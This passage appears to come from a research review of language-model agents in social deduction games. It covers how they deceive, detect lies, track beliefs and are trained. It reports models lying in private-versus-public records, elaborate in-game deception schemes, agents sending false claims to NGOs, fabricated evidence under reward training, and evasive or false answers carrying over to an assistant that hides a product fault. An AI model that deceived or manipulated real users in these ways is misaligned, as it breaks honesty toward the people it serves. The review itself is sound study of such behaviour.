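| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-5-nano | 32% | 36% | 50% |

Most models did best at choosing persuasive statements and worse at reasoning about lies and alternative actions. Random guessing would score 11% on the speech questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on them, but this result calls for some caution because Song and colleagues used the same model to write the questions and the wrong options. It ranked second on votes and fifth on identifying opponents, where the answers come from the games.

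Scoring a model against a winner's choices can be misleading, because the player may have won despite a poor decision, or another option may have been just as good. Song and colleagues reduce this problem by using expert players and having people check the questions. Still, a model that votes differently from the player may have judged the game correctly.

Song and colleagues also tested whether persuasive speech led models to make bad decisions, by rewriting all the players' speeches as neutral summaries that kept the same evidence. This raised decision scores by about 7% for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but by only 1.3% for GPT-5, and it lowered the score for GPT-5-nano. Some models apparently had the evidence they needed but gave too much weight to how forcefully players spoke. Rahimirad and colleagues saw a similar problem in an agent based on the largest Llama model, which did worse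 than one based on a smaller version because it kept agreeing when evil players asked to join the team.

### Whether agents act on the beliefs they report

A probe helps explain an agent's play only if the agent uses the belief it reports. In GRAIL this is certain, because a fixed rule turns beliefs into votes. In an ordinary agent, the same model answers the probe and casts the vote, but it may reason differently each time. Llama-2 70B, for example, did not act on its own predictions in Rock, Paper, Scissors. The results from WereBench also suggest that being better at identifying opponents does not always mean voting better. GPT-5-nano identified opponents better than DeepSeek-R1 but matched the skilled player's vote far less often.

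One simple check is to measure how often a villager votes for the player it has just rated most suspicious. A low rate would need an explanation, since villagers have fewer reasons than werewolves to hide what they think. But the rate could be high only because the model tends to stay consistent with its last answer.

A more convincing test would change the belief and check whether the vote follows. Researchers could replay a game up to the vote with one piece of evidence altered, such as whether a mission succeeded. If the agent's reported suspicion moves from Alice to Dave but its vote does not, the probe is not measuring what drives the vote. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a related design in which agents must influence one another's beliefs to succeed. The researchers vary how deeply each agent may reason about the other's mind, so they can attribute differences in play to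 that restriction.

Asking may also change how the agent plays. Rating every player may lead it to make comparisons it would otherwise have skipped. If the answer stays in its memory, the agent will also read it again on later turns. This could help a forgetful agent, much as the suspicion scores in *WOLF* do, but it could also commit an agent to a bad early guess. Researchers can avoid these effects by asking a copy of the agent and keeping the answer out of the game. However, the copy may work out something that the agent in the game never considered.

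Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning games to have either probes that stay in memory or no probes, and comparing the results. Detecting a change of five percentage points in a win rate near 50% would take about 1,600 games in each group. Detecting a change in vote accuracy would probably take fewer games, because every game contains several votes.

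## How well agents deceive and steer a group

Researchers have to ask an agent what it believes, but they can read everything it says to the other players and often check it against the record of the game. A false statement is not necessarily a lie. If a player says it was in the kitchen when someone found a body, but it was really in the storage room, it may be lying or it may have lost track of where it was. A lie affects the result only if it changes what another player does, for example by persuading someone to vote for the wrong suspect.

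The record is enough to show that the statement is false, but calling it a lie also requires evidence of what the speaker believed. Showing that the lie worked requires knowing what the listeners would have done without it.

### Evidence of what the speaker believed

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, define lies as statements a model believes are false. MASK, a test with over 1,000 scenarios, uses a similar idea outside games. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* explains that MASK separates honesty from accuracy, so a model that sincerely gives the wrong date is inaccurate but honest. Larger models were not necessarily more honest.

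In games, researchers usually infer what an agent believes from its private reasoning. *So Long Sucker*, an analysis of models playing a game of alliances and betrayals, found 107 cases in which a model's private thoughts contradicted its public statements. In one, the model planned to join Blue against Yellow and then betray Blue, but told Yellow that the two of them could both win.

Some behaviour in the same games is harder to classify. Gemini often misled the others without saying anything technically false, for example by presenting its hoarding as a neutral institution. GPT-OSS never used its private channel in 146 games. *So Long Sucker* contrasts lying with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk with no regard for the truth. However, an unused channel means only that there is no record of what the model believed.

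Intent is even harder to establish outside games than in Werewolf, where a werewolf knows its own role and has an obvious reason to hide it. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes 16 models that worked as agents for dozens to hundreds of hours each. None wrote that it intended to lie and then did so, although many made self-serving false statements. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to NGOs and game journalists, most of which contained factual errors. AI Village does not call these lies, because nobody knows what the models intended.

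### Checking claims against the record

In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a game in which a program can check much of what the players say. It works much like Among Us, with five crew members (Geese) and one impostor (the Duck) on a map of ten rooms. Each agent sees pictures of the map and its surroundings, reads a text summary, and has a memory of the rooms it has visited and the players it has met.

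GPT-5.5 breaks each statement into claims, such as where someone was or whom the speaker saw or suspects. An ordinary program then compares each claim with the log, so no model has to judge whether a statement sounds honest. For example, "I was in the kitchen the whole time" counts as a near miss if the speaker was there only briefly.

Yuan and colleagues ran 270 games with three advanced models. Even the strongest agent got 15.1% of its checkable claims about location wrong. Most players are Geese, who normally gain nothing by lying about where they have been, so most of these errors are probably mistakes. But a Duck can make a false claim on purpose to give itself an alibi. Comparing the error rates of the two roles would help separate lies from mistakes. If, for example, 15% of the Geese's claims and 40% of the Ducks' were false, most of the 25-point difference would probably come from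 lies.

The accuser had seen something relevant in 45.0% of cases, and in another 43.4% it relied on what someone had said earlier in the meeting. The remaining 11.5% of accusations had neither kind of support, though an unsupported accusation can still be correct. A group that makes few unsupported accusations can still be easy to fool, because an accusation based on a lie counts as supported. For example, if a Duck falsely says it saw Ben beside the body and a Goose then accuses Ben, the Goose's accusation is supported by the Duck's testimony.

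### Asking the speaker and the listeners

The suspicion scores in *WOLF* come from the other players' judgements of each statement. The speaker also assesses its own honesty, so researchers can score deceiving and detecting separately. The benchmark has four categories of deception, which one can illustrate with a werewolf called Ben whose partner is Carla:

- **Omission:** Ben lists everyone's suspicious votes but leaves out Carla's.
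- **Distortion:** Ben says that Ana changed her story, when she only added a detail.
- **Fabrication:** Ben claims to be the Seer.
- **Misdirection:** Ben asks why Hugo is so quiet just as the others begin to discuss Carla.

Across 100 games and 7,230 statements, werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. This is surprisingly low for players whose role depends on deception. It may be because werewolves can say many harmless things, and because a speaker may not count a true remark that it meant to be misleading. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) defines everything a mafia player says as a lie, which would make the rate 100%. Figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the definitions match.

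When listeners in *WOLF* called a statement deceptive, they were right 71–73% of the time, but their overall accuracy was only about 52%. These figures are hard to reconcile. Let *b* be the share of statements that are deceptive and *f* the share that listeners call deceptive. If 72% of those calls are right, then

accuracy = 1 − b + 0.44f

An accuracy of 0.52 would require *b* to be at least 0.48, far above the werewolves' own rate of 31%. The two figures probably come from different ways of averaging.

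Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to over 60% during the game, while suspicion of villagers and the Doctor settled at 44–46%. The listeners learned something, but slowly, so a werewolf could deceive them without telling a very good lie.

### Measuring whether a lie changed a vote

Foaster.ai's Werewolf tournament records the data needed to study whether a lie worked. According to *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, the harness pairs every public message with the speaker's private thoughts, and it can also record how each player intends to vote before and after the message. If a werewolf privately notes that Hugo is innocent but then accuses him, and the number of players planning to vote Hugo out rises from one to three, the lie seems to have worked.

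But those players might have turned against Hugo anyway. To find out, researchers could restore the game to the moment before the accusation and run it many times, sometimes with the accusation and sometimes with a neutral message in its place. The effect of the lie would be

E[votes for Hugo | accusation] − E[votes for Hugo | neutral message]

This comparison is almost impossible with people because they remember the first version. With agents, a harness can return their memories and the rest of the game to an earlier state.

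### Keeping a deception going

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) studies deception in Secret Hitler with three new measures. Role Identification Accuracy measures how well players work out one another's roles. Deception Retention Rate measures how well a deception holds up from round to round, since a lie that convinces players early may fail later. Game State Impact Rate measures how far a player moves the game in its side's favour.

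The models played the fascist role poorly. Their impact scores were consistently negative, and they often revealed hidden information by accident. Their games were about 40% shorter than human games, and the negative scores suggest that this was because the fascists exposed themselves early, not because they won quickly. Telling models to reason step by step or giving them an internal memory did not help, and fascists' win rates were up to 23.2% worse.

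The models also had trouble with decisions that require no lying. Llama 3.1 70B voted the same way as expert human players 59.7% of the time on yes-or-no votes, where random guessing would match them 50% of the time. Simple rule-based programs matched the experts 86.7% of the time. If fixed rules can predict most expert votes, Llama probably had trouble following the game even before it had to deceive anyone.

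Bauer concludes that current models remain ineffective at complex manipulation over many turns, but that conclusion is now out of date. Llama 3.1 was already more than a year old by the time of the thesis version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (November 2025).

### Whether models hide better than people

Kao and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that models are better than people at deceiving others in conversation. They ran 35 games of Mafia in which GPT-4o played all ten roles, including two mafia members. The agents could speak whenever they chose, as people do in a group chat. The researchers compared these games with 28 existing games between people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

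The detector was another model, GPT-4-Turbo. It read each transcript, without the roles of the eliminated players, and guessed which two players were mafia. Kao and colleagues treat a wrong answer as a sign of good deception. They gave the detector the transcript up to the end of each day, so most games appear several times. The table shows how often the detector identified at least one mafia member.

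| Transcript up to | Games between models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| All transcripts | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

Kao and colleagues say the result holds regardless of the number of days, but it reverses on day 4, though with very few games. The overall difference could easily be luck. Even if we treat all 198 transcripts as independent, which overstates the evidence, a gap this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

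The models' transcripts are also much longer than the human ones, at nearly 30,000 words per game against about 430. The models sent an average of 269 messages per game with 110 words each, while people sent 73 messages with 6 words each. Kao and colleagues doubt that the length confused the detector, because it did better when it saw more days. But each extra day also adds votes and a night killing, so the detector could improve over time even if long messages make the mafia harder to spot.

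A low detection rate can also occur without clever lies, because GPT-4o villagers may sound so much like GPT-4o mafia that they are hard to tell apart. The detector also only reads the game, whereas mafia members in a live game have to survive questions and votes from the other players. GPT-4-Turbo had difficulty finding mafia members in both the human and the agent games, but these results do not establish that models deceive better than people. A fairer test would hold the agents to the length of human messages and have people read both sets of transcripts.

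### Newer models in Blood on the Clocktower

In November 2026, Patel published results for much newer models in Blood on the Clocktower. He spent about $20,000 on the project and ranked the models on 386 games. In each game, copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. The evil team's leader, the Demon, kills someone every night, and the other evil players, called minions, have special powers. The good team wins if it executes the Demon in a daytime vote.

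OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came first, about 430 Elo points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Patel says this means Astra wins about 92% of games between the two. That figure is probably a prediction from the Elo formula, not a count of actual games.

The rating combines results from both teams, so the large gap does not show that Astra is a much better liar. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a Spanish-language account of the benchmark, says that OpenAI's models do better than Anthropic's on the good side, where they are more sceptical of isolated evidence. The two companies' models are almost level on the evil side. Much of Astra's lead may therefore come from being hard to deceive. In AmongUs-X, too, ratings based on wins were a much better guide to how well models detected deception than to how well they deceived.

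Blanco also reports that Astra is 580 points above GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March. That puts GPT-5.4 about 150 points below Opus 4.6 and means that OpenAI's models improved quickly in six months.

Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, has models play mirrored games and reports their win rates for each side. At one point the top two were Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, with almost identical ratings of 1,747 and 1,743. Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% and 58%. Kimi had played only 34 matches and MiMo only 26, so the difference on the evil side could be chance.

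### A sacrifice and a trap

Patel describes two games in detail. In the first, Astra plays evil and Claude Opus 5.5 plays good. The Demon pretends to be the Investigator, a good character who receives information about who might be evil. The Baron, a minion whose power helps the evil team even if he is dead, privately suggests that the Demon accuse him. He explains that he is expendable and that the accusation will be especially convincing if the game has an Undertaker, a good character who learns the role of an executed player.

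The Demon accuses the Baron, whom the village then executes. The real Undertaker learns the Baron's role, announces it, and says the Demon's information must have been genuine. The Demon becomes the most trusted player and keeps killing good players until evil wins.

The Undertaker's conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on how often evil players name their own minions. Suppose the village thinks the Investigator is equally likely to be real or fake. If a real one would name an actual minion 80% of the time and a fake one only 10% of the time, a confirmed accusation raises the probability that the Investigator is real from 50% to 89%. If fake Investigators name their own minions 40% of the time, it rises to only 67%. The sacrifice therefore works best against players who do not expect it. Online Mafia players call this tactic "bussing", so Astra may have learned it from text about such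 games. It still had to recognise that the tactic suited a minion whose power did not depend on staying alive.

In the second game, Opus 5.5 plays evil and Opus 4.6 plays good. One good player is the Saint. If the village executes him, evil wins immediately, so good players are usually very reluctant to execute anyone who claims that role. Halfway through the game, the village has correctly identified the Demon, and the Saint is urging the others to execute the Demon. But if the Demon dies, one of the minions will become the new Demon, and she notes in her private reasoning that the village would have no way of knowing.

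The minion joins the attack on the Demon but proposes that the village execute the Saint the next day if the game continues after the Demon's execution. This sounds sensible because the Demon's death would normally end the game. If the game continues, the village will probably conclude that it killed an innocent player and that the person who pushed for the execution was only pretending to be the Saint. The Saint calls the proposal a "fair deal". Evil wins if the village executes the Saint, so the Demon, who knows he is about to die, uses his last words to hold the village to the bargain.

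The Saint's mistake matters as much as the minion's plan. He knows that his execution would lose the game, so he should not agree to it under any condition. He apparently did not consider that the Demon might have a successor.

The two schemes show three of the four meanings of anticipation:

| Meaning | The Baron's sacrifice | The trap for the Saint |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | An Undertaker would confirm the accusation | The village would blame the Saint if the game continued |
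| Influence | The village comes to trust the Demon | The Saint agrees to his own execution |
| Inquiry | Not shown | Not shown |
| Allowing for being modelled | The Demon builds a reputation for accuracy | The minion looks good because she attacks the Demon |

Neither scheme involves asking questions, possibly because evil players start with most of the information they need. The Baron and the second minion both wrote down their reasons in private, which is better evidence of planning than public messages alone would be.

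### How much two chosen games can show

Patel picked these games because they impressed him. If agents produced a scheme this good in only 1% of games, a set of 386 games would still have a 98% chance of including at least one. The two examples show that such play is possible, but not how common it is or how often similar schemes fail.

Blanco says that the benchmark's website has 538 games with the full reasoning of every player. Researchers could decide in advance what counts as a sacrifice, such as an evil player proposing that a teammate accuse them, and then count every attempt in these games. They could also replay games with and without the proposal to measure whether it helps, since the Demon in the first game might have survived even if the Baron had kept quiet.

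Planning with a copy of oneself, as in the Foaster.ai tournament, is probably easier than planning with a stranger. Patel also acknowledges that the games reveal limits in how well current models reason and plan over a long game. The Saint's bargain looks like a good example, though an older model accepted it.

### Reluctance to lie

A model may do badly at deception because it is unwilling to lie. Suppose one model finds a winning lie in 80% of its games but tells it in only half of those, while another finds one in 40% of its games and always tells it. Both tell a winning lie in 40% of their games, although the first is much better at working out what would deceive the other players.

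Developers can make models less willing to lie. Wang and colleagues tested ways of making dishonest models honest and found that the best were training them on general examples that discourage deception and prompting them to be honest. A model trained this way might play worse as a werewolf even if it understands the other players as well as before.

Reluctance is obvious when a model refuses to play, as Claude Fable 5.1 did in MakeMeSay. It could be harder to notice in a team game, where a reluctant werewolf might give vague answers, keep quiet or confess when asked directly. Bauer's fascists kept revealing secrets, perhaps because they were reluctant to deceive, or perhaps because they had lost track of what was secret. The 31% figure in *WOLF* is also ambiguous, since a werewolf may not need to lie often.

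The Clocktower games suggest that reluctance to deceive is not a serious obstacle for at least some new models. Opus 5.5, playing a minion, set its trap without apparent hesitation. If Blanco is right that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models play the evil side almost equally well, there is also no sign that one company's training holds its models back more than the other's, although it could be holding both back.

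Researchers could test whether a model is reluctant to lie by telling the agents that everyone has agreed to a game in which lying is allowed. If the model's results as a werewolf improve sharply while its results as a villager stay the same, its earlier scores probably understated its ability to deceive. Researchers could also ask the model which of several statements would best mislead the village, without requiring it to make the statement. A model that chooses well but plays badly may be unwilling to lie, but there can be other causes, since Llama-2 failed to act on its predictions even in Rock, Paper, Scissors, which involves no lying.

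The best comparison would use the same model before and after honesty training. If the trained model does worse only when playing the evil side, and still identifies roles and predicts votes as accurately as before, it has probably become less willing to deceive but no worse at anticipating others. Outside researchers could run this test on open models.

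## Whether the skill can be trained and carries over

A developer can train a model to win more games of Werewolf. That matters outside Werewolf only if the model also gets better at something more general, such as judging who is lying. Researchers check this by testing the trained model on held-out tasks, which are tasks it was not trained on.

### Learning from wins and losses

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, and held out Spyfall, The Resistance and Chameleon. Insider is a guessing game in which one player secretly knows a word and the other four know only its category. The players ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions and then guess. If someone guesses the word, they all vote on who knew it from the start, so the Insider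 has to steer the questions without seeming to.

The model first learned to imitate the winning side's turns from 292 games played by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. It then played games itself, and reinforcement learning increased the probability of the actions it took in games it won. The rules determine who wins, so nobody has to judge whether a message was persuasive.

In the second stage, the learning model controlled one player. Frozen copies of the model from the first stage were its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. The model played each starting set-up eight times, and each game received a score relative to the other seven:

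advantage = (reward − average of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the model wins two of the eight games, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Each win then has an advantage of 1.73 and each loss −0.58. If the model wins or loses all eight, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from that set-up. Comparing games with the same roles and seats removes some of the luck. But every turn in a game gets the same score, so training makes a good accusation less likely if the game was lost. These errors cancel out only over many games.

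These are the win rates, with about 360 games behind each figure:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Trained games, against Gemma | Held-out games, against Gemma | Trained games, new opponent | Held-out games, new opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33% | 39% | – | – |
| Untrained, with a strategy playbook | 42% | 43% | – | – |
| After imitation | 57% | 40% | 46% | 32% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81% | 54% | 57% | 38% |

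GPT-5 wrote the playbook for each game after reading records of the untrained model's play. The playbooks added about 6 points on average, though their 4-point gain on held-out games could be due to chance. Imitation barely improved play on the held-out games, so nearly all of the improvement from training there came from reinforcement learning.

The 54% is probably too optimistic, because He and colleagues report the training length that did best on the held-out games, 180 updates. After 240 updates, the model won 86% of the trained games but only 45% of the held-out ones. A second run of the same recipe reached 81% on the trained games after 180 updates and 38% on the held-out ones, no better than the untrained model. Ten runs of a lighter recipe averaged 46% on held-out games, about 7 points above the untrained model and 3 above the playbook. The playbook had the advantage of being written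 for the game being played, but the typical benefit of training still looks modest on unfamiliar games.

Many of the untrained model's mistakes were elementary. In one game of Chameleon with the secret word "handball", the players who were supposed to hint at the word gave "handball" as their clue three times, and the Chameleon won by repeating it. Imitation cut the rate at which these players named the secret word from 90% to 28%. The later gains are harder to attribute to basic competence, because the model won more often even though its share of malformed actions in the held-out games rose from 0.6% after imitation to 5.9% after reinforcement learning.

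### Similar games and unfamiliar opponents

The held-out games share a lot with the trained ones. In all six, a hidden minority plays against a majority, and players speak in turn and vote at the same time. Chameleon and Spyfall also resemble Undercover, since players must show that they know a secret without giving it away. The Resistance differs most, because nobody is eliminated and players judge one another partly by mission results.

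Coordination on the majority side carried over best. In the held-out games, the share of the majority's votes that went to a hidden player rose from 47% to 64%. In Werewolves, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15, and they won 36 of those 37.

This coordination was sometimes crude. In one game, the Seer said that Kathleen and Laura were suspicious because they were pushing for Shirley to be targeted. The other three villagers repeated the speech almost word for word, and Shirley even referred to herself by name. They voted out Kathleen, who was a werewolf. But the trained model played every villager, and copying the Seer is a good policy only when the real Seer is speaking. A werewolf who made such a speech first might get an innocent player removed.

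He and colleagues also entered the model in a tournament of 17 games against nine other models. Its Elo rating was 42 points higher than that of the version trained only by imitation. The gain came from the hidden-role games, with no significant change in bluffing games, alliance games or simple games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Larger and smaller versions of the model also improved at bargaining.

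A new opponent was a harder test for one side than for the other. These win rates cover all six games:

| Side | Opponent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Gemma-3-27B, used in training | 44% | 61% |
| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B, new | 41% | 57% |
| Hidden minority | Gemma-3-27B, used in training | 52% | 74% |
| Hidden minority | Qwen3.8-27B, new | 37.5% | 37.5% |

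The model seems to have learned what deceives Gemma, which didn't help against Qwen3.8. If it had become better at working out what its opponent believes, it should have kept at least some of its advantage. The tournament results fit this interpretation. On the games used in training, the trained model beat Gemma 81% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini had the higher rating against a range of opponents.

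He and colleagues ran one test outside games, using 290 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide a problem, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. The untrained model told outright falsehoods in 62% of them, the imitating model in 47% and the fully trained model in 40%. But reinforcement learning raised the share of evasive or partly false answers from 27% to 39% and did not make truthful answers more common. The model had changed similarly in the games, where it told fewer checkable lies and more often accused players it knew to be innocent. A habit of deception apparently carried over, but the test did not measure persuasion or anticipation. No people took part in the study as players or conversation partners.

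In other training experiments, too, gains carried over best to similar tasks. He et al. cite *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), in which training a model on one kind of negotiation helped most with others that had a similar structure. They also cite work by Sarangi and Salam in which small models trained on theory-of-mind questions improved on questions of the same form but not on ones with a different structure.

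### Rewarding beliefs as well as wins

A final win or loss gives an agent little information about which of its messages helped. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added more frequent feedback in a text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. Before the discussion and after each message, the harness privately prompts every living crewmate to say whom it would vote for and records the probabilities. Here, the answers to this belief probe also serve as training data.

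For listening, the harness knows the true impostor and can correct each crewmate directly. The penalty is

listening loss = −log P(true impostor)

A crewmate's loss is 2.3 if it assigns the real impostor a 10% probability of being the impostor, and 0.7 if it assigns 50%. Training lowers this loss, so the model learns which observations and statements help identify the impostor.

There is no correct answer for what to say, so the method rewards a message by its effect on the crewmates:

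speaking reward = *B* after the message − *B* before it

where *B* is the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates give to the true impostor. Suppose three crewmates give the impostor 20%, 30% and 40%. One of them reports seeing the impostor leave the room where the body was, and the figures become 50%, 40% and 40%. *B* has risen from 0.9 to 1.3, so the reward is 0.4. The impostor trains with the sign reversed, so it gains by lowering *B*.

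When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent, which left the impostor as the only speaker, and then vote out whoever had spoken. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crewmate frozen, so that it could not learn the convention.

The full method won about twice as many games as reinforcement learning on game rewards alone. Most of the improvement came from the listening loss, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Without the listening loss, even a model that started out good at identifying impostors soon lost that ability and voted for everyone equally often. The crewmates' original weakness was therefore mainly in drawing conclusions from the evidence. Once they could draw those conclusions, they often shared useful suspicions without any reward for speaking.

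The model kept its advantage with numbers of players it had not trained on. After several rounds, crewmates still won 51–56% of games against impostors trained specifically to beat them. However, Sarkar and colleagues did not test the model on a different game.

The speaking reward almost trains influence directly, because it depends on what the listeners come to believe. But an agent can earn it without predicting how a particular listener will react, because simply naming a player made the others more likely to vote for that player. The crewmates also often made up evidence, which earns as much reward as a true report if it turns the others against the right suspect.

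Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, provide more evidence for rewarding inference. They first trained agents only on wins and losses in six games, with erratic results. In Werewolf, the win rate rose to 88% during training and then fell to 38%. When they instead rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for identifying hidden roles from transcripts, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf.

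The gains were larger when more evidence was available. A villager's score for identifying the werewolves rose from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. If the model had only learned to format its answers properly, the first-day score should have risen just as much.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on wins and losses alone does not reliably teach social deduction, which seems to conflict with the 81% from the November study. The results may differ because Qwen3-4B was trained to imitate winning games before its reinforcement learning began. The two studies agree more on held-out games, where He and colleagues' results also varied widely from run to run.

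Models can also be trained to reason explicitly about their counterparts. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, GPT-5.2 wrote examples in which a negotiator inferred what the other wanted, anticipated its response and then made a move. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these examples negotiated better, without any reinforcement learning. The examples also contained GPT-5.2's moves, so measuring the value of the reasoning requires comparing this model with one trained on the moves alone.

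### What helped in the MINDGAMES arena

Several teams in the MINDGAMES competition tested their agents with and without particular parts. RLGaming, which won the small-model division of Secret Mafia, reported these win rates for successive versions of an agent based on Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 21.7% |
| With a better prompt | 25.0% |
| With memory and written deductions as well | 16.7% |
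| The same design after fine-tuning | 45.0% |

The memory stored what players had said and a running guess about each player's role. The team fine-tuned the model on more than 10,000 examples from games played by the larger GPT-OSS-120B. *MINDGAMES* concludes that extra structure often makes performance worse unless the model has learned to use it, perhaps because an untrained model writes unreliable summaries and then relies on them.

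The drop from 25% to 16.7% is weak evidence by itself. All four percentages would fit 60 games per version, and if that is how many were played, the drop is only five games and could easily be luck. But the team Tungsten independently found that its Qwen3-8B agent did worse when it could choose what to remember between turns. The rise to 45% is too large to dismiss as luck, but it does not show that the memory became useful. RLGaming did not report results for a fine-tuned agent without the memory, which might have done just as well. The agent could have learned strategy, record-keeping and the correct format all at once from the larger model's games.

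Another entry, based on GPT-5-nano, comes closer to separating the deficits. It initially won 52% of its games. Adding software that extracted the phase of the game, the living players and the legal targets raised this to 62%, which suggests that the model had been losing games because it tracked the state poorly. Asking it to write down its beliefs, goals and plans raised the win rate to 70%, and adding lessons from its own practice games raised it to 78%. Of these additions, the lessons seem most likely to have supplied missing strategy. However, the team added the parts in a fixed order, and each might have contributed more or less in a different order.

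Almost all of this improvement was on the village side, where the win rate rose from 16% to 60%. As mafia, the agent won 88–96% of its games throughout, so it had little room to improve. An entry based on GPT-5-mini improved on both sides by using one call to the model to estimate everyone's role and another to choose a strategy and a message. Its win rate as a villager rose from 8.3% with a minimal prompt to 75%, and its win rate as mafia rose from 25% to 62.5%.

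A village with no special roles would win about 13% of such games by voting at random, so the first version of this agent was no better than chance as a villager. Avoiding illegal moves would probably have raised it only to about that level, so the rest of the gain must have come from better inference, better persuasion or both. Mafia members already know who is on which side, which may be why help with inference did less for them. One of their problems was revealing their role by accident, as Tungsten's simplest agent often did. Keeping the model's private reasoning out of its public messages prevented this without any training. Several teams also found their models reluctant to lie.

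The illegal moves have more than one cause. In the final stage, 45 of the recorded errors in Secret Mafia were attempts to protect a player who had already been eliminated, so the agents had clearly failed to keep track of the game. The other 399 were invalid moves. *MINDGAMES* also attributes these to outdated information, but some could be formatting mistakes.

Training also helped in the arena's other games. In2AI's fine-tuned Qwen3-8B finished first across Colonel Blotto, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames in the unrestricted division, ahead of agents based on GPT-5. It had trained on those games, and the competition did not test it on any others. RLGaming found that its fine-tuned agents had specialised against particular opponents in Colonel Blotto and tended to betray everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

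### Familiar games in disguise

An agent may also do well because its training data included writing about the game. People have published strategy guides and discussions for Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon, and a model that has memorised them could give good advice or copy a well-known trick without working out what its opponents believe.

Models' scores on a game can be affected by whether its text has been published. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested models on *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game whose script is widely available online. Models that reproduced the script more closely scored higher. This relationship disappeared when the researchers masked the names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason.

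One way to test whether a model's skill carries over is to rename everything in a familiar game. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, turned tic-tac-toe into a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit on a three-by-three grid where every line adds up to 15, so the best moves are the same. Models often named the original game in their reasoning. In a harder version, with 5 added to every number, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named it only about a quarter of the time but still chose an optimal move 99% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B's rate of optimal moves fell from 90% to 78%. Recall therefore cannot explain all of the good play, but a model that plays a disguised game well may still have recognised it.

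The choice of new names also affects performance. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested models on 35 games after replacing the terms in the rules. Ordinary dictionary words lowered performance most and random strings least, probably because the words' usual meanings conflicted with the rules. Calling the werewolves "bakers" might therefore lower the score of a model that reasons well.

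Changing the rules so that the usual advice is wrong would be more informative. Suppose a Seer in a six-player game with two werewolves checks another player, and the result is correct only 60% of the time. Before the check, the chance that the player is a werewolf is 2/5. If the result is "werewolf", it becomes

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 50%

In the ordinary game, the Seer's report is always correct. If the rules make it less reliable, an agent that relies on familiar strategy may still treat it as proof, while one that works from the rules should look for more evidence. Researchers could test agents under both sets of rules, with familiar and meaningless role names, and measure how often villagers follow the Seer's report. Win rates would be less useful, because even villagers who played perfectly would win less often with worse information.

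Two existing projects could supply material. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester, who usually wins such games by getting voted out, so suspicious behaviour alone is no longer enough reason to vote for someone. However, its prompts tell villagers what to look for and to discuss who the Jester might be. A test of familiarity should provide the rules without this advice. Song and colleagues used a model to make small changes to recorded Werewolf games and work out the best action in each new situation. They used these actions as tempting wrong answers in their quiz, but researchers could also show an agent the original and altered situations and check whether its choice changes when it should.

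Familiarity also makes the held-out results in the November study harder to interpret. Spyfall, The Resistance and Chameleon are commercial games that may have been described in Qwen3-4B's pretraining data, so reinforcement learning could have made the model use strategies it had already learned. He and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether this kind of training creates new abilities or makes models use existing ones more often. Adding a newly invented game to the held-out set would help distinguish the two, since the pretraining data could not have included a guide to it.
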